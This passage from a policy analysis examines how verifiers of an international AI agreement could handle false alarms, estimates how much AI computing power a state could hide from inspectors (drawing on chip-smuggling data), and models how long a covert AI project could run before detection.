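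The US government nevertheless took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. On 4 November, the CIA (1997) said the event was "almost certainly" unrelated to the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. An outside panel still declined to say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

The monitoring network was expected to process about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would raise 20 false alarms a year, so the procedure for resolving alarms matters as much as the sensors. The test-ban treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections to settle such cases, but the treaty was not in force in 1997 and still isn't.

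### Kumchang-ni, 1998–99

In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni, which could have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework's ban on new graphite-moderated reactors. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working at the site. Some observers thought the excavation was large enough for a reactor and that nearby dams and a pipeline would supply its cooling water.

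Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, urged caution. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he argued that members of the US intelligence community had leaked the story to influence policy. He had seen on visits to North Korea that the country used underground facilities for many purposes, and he wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for access. In March 1999 it dropped the demand and agreed to a visit. The United States provided food aid, which it described as purely humanitarian. A team of 14 measured and filmed the tunnels from 20 to 22 May. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Washington concluded in June that the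 site did not violate the Agreed Framework, and it was unchanged at a second visit in May 2000.

The visit was much better evidence of the site's condition at the time than of North Korea's intentions. The State Department said that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would be expected, so the tunnels might have been just as empty if North Korea had been planning a reactor. The measurements were more informative because they showed that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* notes that substantial modifications could have changed this.

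It has since become less certain that the suspicion was a false alarm. Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, identify a probable test site for nuclear weapons components about 1 km from the tunnels. Their earliest image of the site is from 2010, so it does not establish what was there in 1999. If they are right, the suspicion about the tunnels was still wrong, but there may have been nuclear weapons work nearby.

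The suspicion about Kumchang-ni was also easier to resolve than a gap in chip records would be, because inspectors knew which site to visit. If an honest state's records were 200,000 H100e short, opening any one building to inspectors would not prove that the missing chips no longer exist.

### Whether one hit is enough

Layered verification relies on the idea that a verifier needs to catch a secret cheater only once, but this works only if an alarm means cheating. In the invented case, 76 percent of the states that set off an alarm are honest. A cheater that sets off an alarm can therefore claim that it was false, and the verifier often won't be able to prove otherwise.

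A single alarm is enough to start an investigation, and the investigators must then determine whether the cause was innocent or cheating. The parties can make this easier by testing their equipment together beforehand, recording how often it fails for innocent reasons, and agreeing on how many unexplained faults a year they will tolerate.

Suppose honest equipment produces an average of five unexplained mismatches a year, and the verifier investigates any state that reports ten or more. If the mismatches occur at random, an honest state has about a 3 percent chance of being investigated in a given year. A cheater whose violation adds an average of five more has a 54 percent chance. If testing cut the average from honest equipment to one a year, the verifier could lower its threshold to four. The chance of investigation would then fall to 2 percent for an honest state and rise to 85 percent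 for the cheater. Making a single detection strong evidence of cheating is therefore largely a matter of ordinary engineering to remove innocent faults.

### What a wrong accusation costs

Under the one-alarm rule, an honest state would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. If each alarm led to an accusation, most honest members would eventually be accused of cheating. After the Kara Sea alert, Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. A wrongly accused party to an AI agreement might go further by restricting inspectors, making accusations of its own, or leaving the agreement. Even an unproven suspicion can harm a state. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported that the discrepancy at the Tokai fuel plant put Japan in an awkward position when it became public in 1994, because Japan was pressing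 North Korea to account for its plutonium.

An accusation can also expose the source behind it. If the accusation is wrong, the accuser may lose an agent or reveal what its satellites can detect, and gain nothing. Queries and clarifications are safer because the verifier can often base them on a public record or an ordinary discrepancy.

False alarms can also discredit the inspectors. Richards and Kim thought the Kara Sea event demonstrated an excellent ability to monitor the Russian test site, but some people used it to argue that nobody could verify the test ban. In the invented case, if governments came to dismiss half of all alarms, the 59 percent chance of detection would in effect fall to about 29 percent. Prompt corrections would help limit this damage. In 1997, a US official instead withdrew permission for the director of the monitoring center to present the center's analysis at a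 scientific meeting.

Some false reports would be deliberate. An insider might invent a story for money, or for asylum, as Curveball probably did. A rival government might fabricate a tip to get inspectors into a sensitive data center. Suppose that each year one state in ten, whether or not it was complying, became the target of a fabricated insider report. In the hypothetical case, the likelihood ratio of an alarm from the whistleblower channel would then fall from 5 to 1.6, and real whistleblowers would find it harder to be taken seriously.

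An agreement could limit how many challenge inspections each party may request in a year, or make the requesting party pay if inspectors find nothing. Either rule would discourage fabricated tips, but it would also discourage sincere requests based on weak evidence. In the invented case, about half of the states that reach the inspection stage are honest.

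## How much computing power a state could hide

The invented case assumes that a state has hidden 200,000 H100e. A real state could hide only the chips it managed to keep out of other people's records or make in secret. Since late 2025, several researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power that could be, with results from 10,000 to about 3 million H100e. Much of the difference arises because the researchers measure different things.

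### Building an estimate

The estimate works like a stocktake:

hidden compute = chips made − chips located + secret production − failures

"Chips made" is the total manufacturers have produced and sold, and "chips located" is the number the verifier has traced to a known place. Secret production means chips a factory makes without reporting them. Failures are chips that no longer work.

The formula gives unmonitored compute, which includes chips that nobody is hiding. A covert project can use only the chips its own government can obtain. The worldwide figure is therefore an upper limit on what any one state has hidden.

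Chips that broke before the agreement remain in the sales records and look like hidden ones. After the agreement, the hidden stock shrinks as chips in it fail.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that manufacturers have made 20 million H100e and 5 percent of them failed before the agreement began. Inspectors have located 18.62 million of the 19 million that should still work, which leaves 380,000 missing. Factories secretly make another 50,000 a year, and 5 percent of the unmonitored chips fail each year. After two years, about 440,000 H100e are unmonitored. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

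| Input | Range | Unmonitored after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 19.8 to 20.2 million | 270,000 to 610,000 |
| Chips located | 18.81 to 18.43 million | 270,000 to 610,000 |
| Failed before the agreement | 7% to 3% | 100,000 to 800,000 |
| Secret production | 0 to 100,000 a year | 340,000 to 540,000 |
| Later failures | 10% to 2% a year | 400,000 to 460,000 |

The result depends mostly on the opening stock. A 1 percent error in the number of chips made changes the result by about 170,000, because the calculation subtracts one very large number from another. Doubling secret production adds only about 100,000. A verifier with limited time should therefore start with the manufacturers' old sales records and evidence of how many chips have already failed.

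### What sales records can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, apply this kind of accounting to the world's actual chips, using data Epoch AI compiled from public sources. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

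Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5 percent of the total. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The estimate rests on a judgment about how much further tracing would achieve, and the missing chips would probably belong to many owners in many countries.

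Koopmanschap and Barten give their totals in "chips", but these are probably H100e, because they are close to the figures from Epoch AI's smuggling study. That study implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million. The distinction between chips and H100e matters because one new chip can equal several older ones. Even H100e totals from different researchers may not match exactly, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that is unusually fast at 8-bit work therefore counts for more in Epoch AI's totals.

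Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. That search covered only large, visible sites and relied on public documents and satellite images, so inspectors with legal powers could do much better.

According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A register of buyers would have listed an owner for all 136,000, so it would have missed the gap of about 50,000 that a count at the sites would reveal. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the missing processors went to China.

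An agreement could require a census of AI chips instead of relying on public data. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes one that would combine chipmakers' records with any existing government registries. Aarne and Petrie favor a low threshold for registration because a registry costs little to run and a low threshold would make it easier to extend controls to weaker chips later. They think the census could probably reduce unaccounted computing power to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. If so, finding the remaining AI chips would bring little benefit, because a determined cheater could use consumer hardware instead. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

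Scher and colleagues are more cautious about the remainder. They think it is feasible to bring most AI chips into monitored facilities and expect inspectors could find the large data centers within days or weeks, but they call it a significant challenge to rule out a secret project on undeclared chips.

### Why a search for buildings cannot set the limit

Hidden chips need a building, power and cooling to run, so a verifier could also look for the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why smaller sites are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-meter container with nothing on the outside to distinguish it.

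A small test supports the 10-megawatt figure. Software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide these sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try, a verifier can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They concede that how much a state could hide is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

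These figures limit the size of one site, but a state could have several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 AI chips. It therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centers. On this view, tracking chips limits the size of a covert project, and searching for buildings provides a second chance to detect it.

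### Secret factories and worn-out chips

Secret production is probably the smallest source of hidden computing power today. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A factory for less powerful chips would be easier to hide, and those chips would eventually matter if the computing power needed for a violation keeps falling. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the small clusters that a verifier would already be struggling to detect.

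A known factory could also produce more than it reports. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts a Chinese company's expected output of its newest AI chips at 750,000 in one year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. If a tenth of that output went unreported, the state would gain 75,000 chips a year, probably equivalent to fewer H100e because Chinese chips lag behind foreign ones. That is small compared with the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Underreporting would matter more if China's output grew quickly before an agreement began.

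The failure rate of AI chips is poorly known. A participant in the online discussion of one proposed agreement said, without giving a source, that an AI chip lasts about five years in use. If a fifth of the hidden chips in the invented case failed each year, 128,000 of the original 200,000 H100e would still work after two years. At 5 percent a year, about 180,000 would. Chip failures would make little difference to a two-year project, but they could cripple one that needed ten years and had no source of replacements.

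### Two forecasts for a future agreement

In response to the objection that China would cheat on MIRI's draft treaty, a MIRI researcher wrote that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring. The researcher guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, assuming that the parties would locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and that the unmonitored number would then fall as chips wore out. The range is not based on a calculation.

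The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made a more detailed attempt in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI starting in the late 2020s. According to a passage from its supplement on covert projects that readers have quoted in online discussions, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute by the start of the deal, with 80 percent confidence.

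The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and that both its effort and the American countermeasures are competent. The range covers only what China could get without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation, so it allows for warning signs that fall short of proof.

Readers also quote a median from the same research of 1.5 million H100e for the covert project, which a reply in the discussion describes as the figure before accounting for detection. In the scenario branch with a Chinese covert project, the assumed size is about 500,000 H100e, compared with a world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

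At that stock, 0.1 to 1.4 percent is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Both the 1.5 million median (0.75 percent) and the scenario's 500,000 (0.25 percent) lie within that range. The median still looks high, because the range's geometric midpoint is about 0.4 percent, or 750,000 H100e. The allowance for detection or a larger world stock when the deal begins might explain the difference.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. This is just above the top of the quoted range. It is consistent with that range if read as a worst case, but reading it as a central estimate would make the project look more pessimistic than it is.

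### Chip smuggling as a real test

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the ban a year later. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about 3 percent of the world's stock.

Epoch AI reached that figure by two methods. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so analysts can count the chips at either end.

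The diversion method begins with the publicly alleged cases, 12 in all from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then adjusts the total in three steps:

1. It gives the two largest cases their own ranges. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of that is right. For Megaspeed it assumes between none and all of the missing 50,000 chips.
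2. It discounts all the allegations, because many are unproven. The median assumption is that 80 percent of what is reported is accurate.
3. It divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public, with a median of about 25 percent.

A rough estimate uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the other 30,000 or so add up to about 191,000. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 153,000, and dividing that by 0.245 gives about 620,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which samples each full range thousands of times, has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

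Most of that width comes from the third step. With the same rough numbers, the total is 1.5 million if 10 percent of smuggling becomes public and about 250,000 if 60 percent does. Epoch AI gives the top of its 90 percent range for this rate as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a footnote. The 25 percent median comes partly from estimates of how often authorities detect tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI argues that detecting a smuggling scheme is easier than intercepting a single shipment, because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deals. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

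The resale method uses sales in China, where selling the banned chips is legal and sellers look for customers fairly openly. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that never pass through a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent of the total.

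Using the geometric mean of each range, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each would sell 118,000 chips in 2024. Adding the missing 18 percent of the total brings this to roughly 144,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers and because a few very large dealers could account for much of the trade.

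Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion method. This narrows the 90 percent interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, but the narrowing is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. The methods use some of the same sources and probably count some of the same chips, and both could miss a scheme that neither prosecutors nor reporters had heard of. The combined interval is therefore probably too narrow.

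Other estimates are lower but compatible. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. From that figure, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's resale method also follows the CNAS model, so agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate studies would be.

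Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's is 216,000. The gap is wider in H100e, where Epoch AI's median is 480,000 and ChinaTalk's is 312,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were the newest and fastest models.

The public cases also varied widely in size. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. If investigators had missed those two, the public evidence would have covered about 30,000 H100e instead of 282,000. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 1,000 H100e. A verifier that traces many small shipments may therefore learn how smuggling works and still miss nearly all of the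 volume.

### How far export controls resemble a treaty

Export controls and an AI agreement would track the same chips, rely on the same manufacturers' records and face the same difficulty of seeing inside China. Some checks are similar too. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless lists the chips as smuggled.

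In other respects, smuggling chips is easier than hiding them under a treaty. China never agreed to the American controls, and it has no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors. A company that buys smuggled chips can run them in an ordinary data center. Under an agreement, the state would also have to hide the chips at home, where foreign inspectors could ask for visits. The smuggling figures might therefore overstate how much a treaty party could hide.

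Estimates of smuggled chips might also understate how much computing power a state could hide, because a government that kept its own chips off the register would need fewer dealers of the kind reporters were able to count. The estimates also exclude chips that a state bought legally or made itself, which it could set aside if it were preparing to cheat. Epoch AI's median estimate is that such chips made up about two-thirds of China's computing power.

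Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 can be compared fairly directly with Plan A's range, since both concern a year of acquisition by China. The median estimate is 480,000 H100e, about 2.2 percent of the world's stock at the end of that year. If three-quarters of this escaped public notice, as the 25 percent detection rate implies, the unnoticed part was 360,000 H100e, or about 1.6 percent of that stock, slightly above Plan A's upper limit of 1.4 percent.

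The comparison is imperfect because the American government may have unpublished evidence, and some published allegations are not backed by unambiguous evidence. Still, if Epoch AI's median is right, export controls would have to work better than they did in 2025 to keep a one-year effort within Plan A's range. The AI Futures Project assumes they would, since its estimate depends on competent American execution. Its lower limit of 0.1 percent would require cutting the unnoticed flow to about a sixteenth of the 2025 level.

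### The published figures side by side

The shares in the table are based on a total stock of 20 million H100e for the MIRI researcher and 22 million for Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, the total implied by Epoch AI's study. The Plan A figures use the scenario's total of 200 million. Shares not given in the sources were calculated from these totals.

| Estimate | Date | Amount | What it assumes | Share of world compute |
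|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | July 2026 | About 1 million chips, probably H100e | Investigators trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner | 5% |
| MIRI researcher | After November 2025 | 10,000–500,000 H100e | A treaty like MIRI's draft is in force; personal guess | 0.05–2.5% |
| Plan A, quoted range | July 2026 | 200,000–2.8 million H100e | One year of diversion by China, no unambiguous evidence; 80% interval | 0.1–1.4% |
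| Plan A, quoted median | July 2026 | 1.5 million H100e | Before accounting for detection | 0.75% |
| Plan A, scenario | July 2026 | About 500,000 H100e | One Chinese covert project | 0.25% |
| *Introducing Plan A* | July 2026 | About 3 million H100e | The parties find 98.5% of existing chips | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) | Chips smuggled to China through 2025; 90% interval | 3% (1.3–7%) |
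| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) | The same, projected from the CNAS figure; 90% interval | 2% (0.9–6%) |
| CNAS (2025) | June 2025 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone | Not given |

Much of the spread between the estimates comes from the date of the agreement. The MIRI researcher's upper limit and the Plan A scenario are both 500,000 H100e, which is 2.5 percent of the stock in 2025 but 0.25 percent of the stock assumed for 2029. The hidden cluster in the invented case would be 1 percent of the 2025 stock and 0.1 percent of the 2029 stock. Estimates should therefore give a date with any number of H100e and a total with any percentage.

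The estimates also cover different chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's million includes every chip in the world that investigators fail to trace, whether or not anyone is hiding it. Epoch AI counts chips that crossed a border illegally, including those that prosecutors already know about. Only Plan A estimates what one state could deliberately gather and keep without being clearly caught, which is the quantity a verifier most needs. Its range also depends on the most assumptions about how two governments would behave.

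The estimate also depends heavily on how long a state has to prepare. The AI Futures Project allows one year of diversion, but negotiations between Washington and Beijing could last longer, and a government that expected an agreement could start early. If China had diverted chips at the 2025 rate for two years, the total would have doubled, but each additional purchase would also have increased the chance of leaving evidence. A rate per year would make the AI Futures Project's figure easier to apply to other negotiations.

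The chance of detection is just as important but harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's diversion method, lowering the assumed detection rate from 60 to 10 percent multiplies the estimate by six, a far larger change than any reasonable doubt about the reported cases would cause. Plan A's range has the same uncertainty, because whether a state can hide compute "without unambiguous evidence" depends on how well the verifier does. If a state tried to hide 1 million H100e and had an even chance of leaving such evidence, an estimate that excluded detected attempts would be lower than one that counted everything the state had acquired.

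### Could the parties find almost every chip?

The 98.5 percent claim is the most ambitious in the debate. Its supporters argue that most AI chips sit in data centers too large to hide easily, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would reveal where the rest are. In Plan A, the parties would then move nearly all chips to licensed sites that the other side could inspect.

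Locating 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted from public data would leave about 300,000 unlocated. To achieve this, the parties would have to confirm the location of every chip with a known owner and find about 93 percent of the 4.5 million without one. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million would require finding 78 percent of those 4.5 million. Public data is a poor guide to what governments could achieve, because they could compel companies to disclose their records and Epoch AI could not. But the Megaspeed case suggests that even the chips with a known owner might not all be where the records put them.

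Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the AI 2040 plan depends more on trust than claimed, because the parties would still have to trust each other's opening declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Friedman also notes that core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is behind schedule, by the project's own assessment. Yet the scenario reaches declarations covering roughly 99 percent of the world's AI compute in about three years. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain would also have to agree, and he expects each to demand something in return.

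Part of this objection concerns what chips do at declared sites, where the unfinished technology matters most. Counting chips needs less new technology. The seller's records reduce the need to trust Chinese declarations about chips that China buys from abroad, but not about chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home, because the maker, the buyer and the auditors all answer to the same government. Friedman's point about opening declarations is strongest for these domestic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the same gap in their analysis, which does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

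The AI Futures Project has written that it remains substantially uncertain about its numbers, that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and that further work could improve the analysis a great deal. One member thought it very likely that the parties would eventually discover a covert project of 500,000 H100e, though they were less sure of this than of the improved monitoring that the scenario assumes for 2040. A critic in the same discussions put the chance of espionage uncovering a covert project at over 70 percent in a world where governments had already dismantled the supply chain for advanced chips. None of these judgments comes with a published model of how spies or inspectors would find the chips.

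## How long a hidden project could run before it mattered

Hidden chips become dangerous when they produce an AI system that gives its owner a military or economic advantage the other parties can't undo in time. Breaking the agreement is much easier, because the MIRI draft's limit on training compute is lower than what many existing models used.

A verifier therefore has to find the project before it produces a decisive result, but can still be in time after the first violation. Its chances depend on the probability of detection each year and the number of years the project needs.

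### Detection over several years

Suppose the verifier has a chance h of detecting the project in any one year, and a project that escapes one year is no harder to detect in the next. The chance of detecting it within T years is then

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of detection | Three-year project | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
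| 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

If the verifier has a 20 percent chance of detecting a hidden project each year, it catches a three-year project 49 percent of the time and a ten-year project 89 percent of the time. Slowing a project down can therefore make up for weak detection. To reach a 90 percent chance of catching the project, the verifier needs a yearly chance of 54 percent if the project takes three years, but only 21 percent if it takes ten.

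Detection also has to leave time to act. If the parties need a year after the first alarm to stop the work, they have to detect a three-year project within its first two years, and the chance of doing so is 36 percent instead of 49. For the ten-year project, the chance drops only from 89 to 87 percent.

Nobody would know in advance how long the project would take, and this uncertainty favors the cheater. A project certain to take ten years has an 11 percent chance of finishing undetected. If the project is equally likely to take three years or 17, the average is still ten, but the chance rises to 27 percent, and nearly all of that increase comes from the possibility that it takes only three years.

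### When the yearly chances are not independent

The formula overstates the chance of detection if surviving one year makes a project more likely to survive the next. Suppose again that a common cause has a 30 percent chance of hiding the project from every channel for good, while the average chance of detection in the first year is still 20 percent. The verifier then catches the three-year project 44 percent of the time, not much worse than before, but catches the ten-year project only 68 percent of the time instead of 89. A project's slowness is therefore less reassuring than the formula implies.

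Detection may also be most likely at the start, when a state has to divert chips, prepare a site and recruit staff. If the verifier has a 40 percent chance of detecting the project during that phase and a 10 percent chance in each later year, it catches the three-year project 56 percent of the time and the ten-year project 79 percent.

The odds of detecting a hidden project could rise or fall in later years. A participant in an online discussion of hidden chips expects them to rise, because staff and leaders change, some of them talk, and owners may be tempted to sell chips to buy-back programs. Allison and Herzog's nuclear model gives a reason to expect them to fall, because in it evasion improves smoothly and detection only in jumps. Allison and Herzog conclude that detection may eventually not be enough unless governments also control the technology that makes cheating easier. For AI,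 this would mean trying to slow the project down as well as find it.

### Plan A's argument that a hidden project would be slow

The most detailed argument about the length of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, the parties let AI rise to the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then hold it there for several years. The plan works only if a hidden project can't get to a decisive result first. The argument has three steps:

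1. Computing power is a key driver of AI progress.
2. A covert project would have about 500,000 H100e, while the world would have some 200 million, with about half of that going to AI research and development.
3. The covert project would therefore need more than a decade.

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030, and an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in about 2031. To one reader, the branch with a Chinese covert project seemed to imply that the project would match top human experts in 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that it would have far less compute.

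Half a million H100e is one four-hundredth of the world's stock, but that fraction exaggerates a covert project's handicap, because no single company would have the whole stock. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors makes a better comparison, saying a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. The author puts the chance that such a project goes undetected and builds AI that matches top human experts before 2040 at around 10 percent. The author also sees about a 50 percent chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly weakened by then, so on these figures the hidden project is the smaller risk.

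How much a thirtyfold handicap slows a project depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. As a rough illustration, assume the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to some power. If the power is 1, a project with a thirtieth of the compute moves at a thirtieth of the speed. If the power is lower, other things, such as good ideas, matter more.

| Power | Time to do one year of a leading lab's work | Chance of being caught by then, at 20% a year |
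|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | Over 99% |
| 0.75 | 13 years | 94% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 71% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 years | 41% |

The 13 or 14 years that the reader inferred from the scenario correspond to a power of slightly more than 0.75. This only illustrates what the AI Futures Project's conclusion requires, since the group has its own, more detailed model. If the true power were 0.5, a covert project might finish in half the time the plan assumes.

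### Whether progress needs that many chips

Some evidence suggests that much AI research needs little compute. MIRI cites early research which found that developers used less compute than 16 H100s provide to make and test about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it studied. The 200,000 H100e in the invented case could run 12,500 experiments at once, each using 16 H100e.

MIRI gives a partial answer, noting that many innovations have to be tested at a larger scale before anyone knows whether they work, and that the research it cites did not consider this. One participant in the discussion of Plan A claims that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. Both figures could be right if ideas that take little compute to discover contribute little until someone tests them in large training runs.

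A hidden project also needs skilled people. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important AI researchers stopped working on frontier systems, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If this is right, recruiting leading researchers would speed up a covert project but also make it easier to notice, because inspectors can keep track of 500 people.

The most radical objection is that someone might discover a different AI design, perhaps one modeled on the brain, that needs far less compute. One critic assumes that a human brain performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. On that assumption, 200,000 H100e would have the raw computing power of 200,000 brains. But estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude, and raw power is useless without the right algorithm. The reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to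 Plan A* is that sudden improvements of this kind have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like designs. This makes an early breakthrough unlikely, but it doesn't limit how much damage one could do.

### Algorithms that leak to the hidden project

Plan A would require companies to publish their research methods, so a covert project could use nearly every improvement that the legal projects made. Compute doesn't spread this way, so the AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from larger training runs and wants regulators to slow improvements in algorithms.

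The speed of that improvement matters a great deal, because each gain in efficiency lets the same hidden chips do more. The next table shows how long a project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute would need to make up the difference through better algorithms alone.

| Gain in efficiency | Time to make up a thirtyfold gap | Chance of being caught by then, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold per decade | 15 years | 96% |
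| 100-fold per decade | 7.4 years | 81% |
| 1,000-fold per decade | 4.9 years | 67% |
| Threefold per year | 3.1 years | 50% |

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate as an estimate for recent years. Another reader of the scenario thinks software usually improves 100-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade. A member of the AI Futures Project imagines a hidden project gaining 10-fold to 100-fold over about ten years if governments had halted AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on sharply cutting the recent rate of improvement and on preventing the covert team from doing much better than everyone else. Even if the covert project made up the gap, it would only have the effective compute that a leading lab had before the deal, and it might still be some way from a decisive result.

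Publishing everything might discourage companies from doing research, since competitors could copy the results. But according to one participant in the discussion, a member of the team conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. A critic wants governments to restrict publication instead. The objection is that if Chinese officials worked in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones, both governments would still learn of any very efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. Secrecy would hinder smaller groups more than the two states with the most hidden chips.

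*Introducing Plan A* accepts that this problem sets a time limit on any agreement. If a dangerous AI could eventually be trained on an ordinary university's computers, anyone might have a few suitable machines hidden, and the parties could no longer verify a deal without trusting each other. Another commenter suggests using the amount of compute that a strong AI system requires as the plan's main tripwire. This would be useful because the parties can measure that amount on legal systems without finding the hidden project.

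### Starting before or after AI automates AI research

The same hidden cluster is more dangerous if the agreement begins late. If a decisive result were one year of a leading lab's work away, a project running 13 times slower would need 13 years. If the result were only three months away, the project would need a little over three years, and a verifier with a 20 percent yearly chance of detection would have about a 50 percent chance of catching it before it finished.

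The distance might shrink quickly once AI systems can do AI research themselves. A state could then secretly keep a copy of such a system and run many instances of it as researchers on its chips, so it would have much less need for the human experts whom inspectors could watch. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. The AI Futures Project is also more worried about covert projects if the deal starts after AI has automated much of the coding in AI research, and its scenario has the deal start a year before that point.

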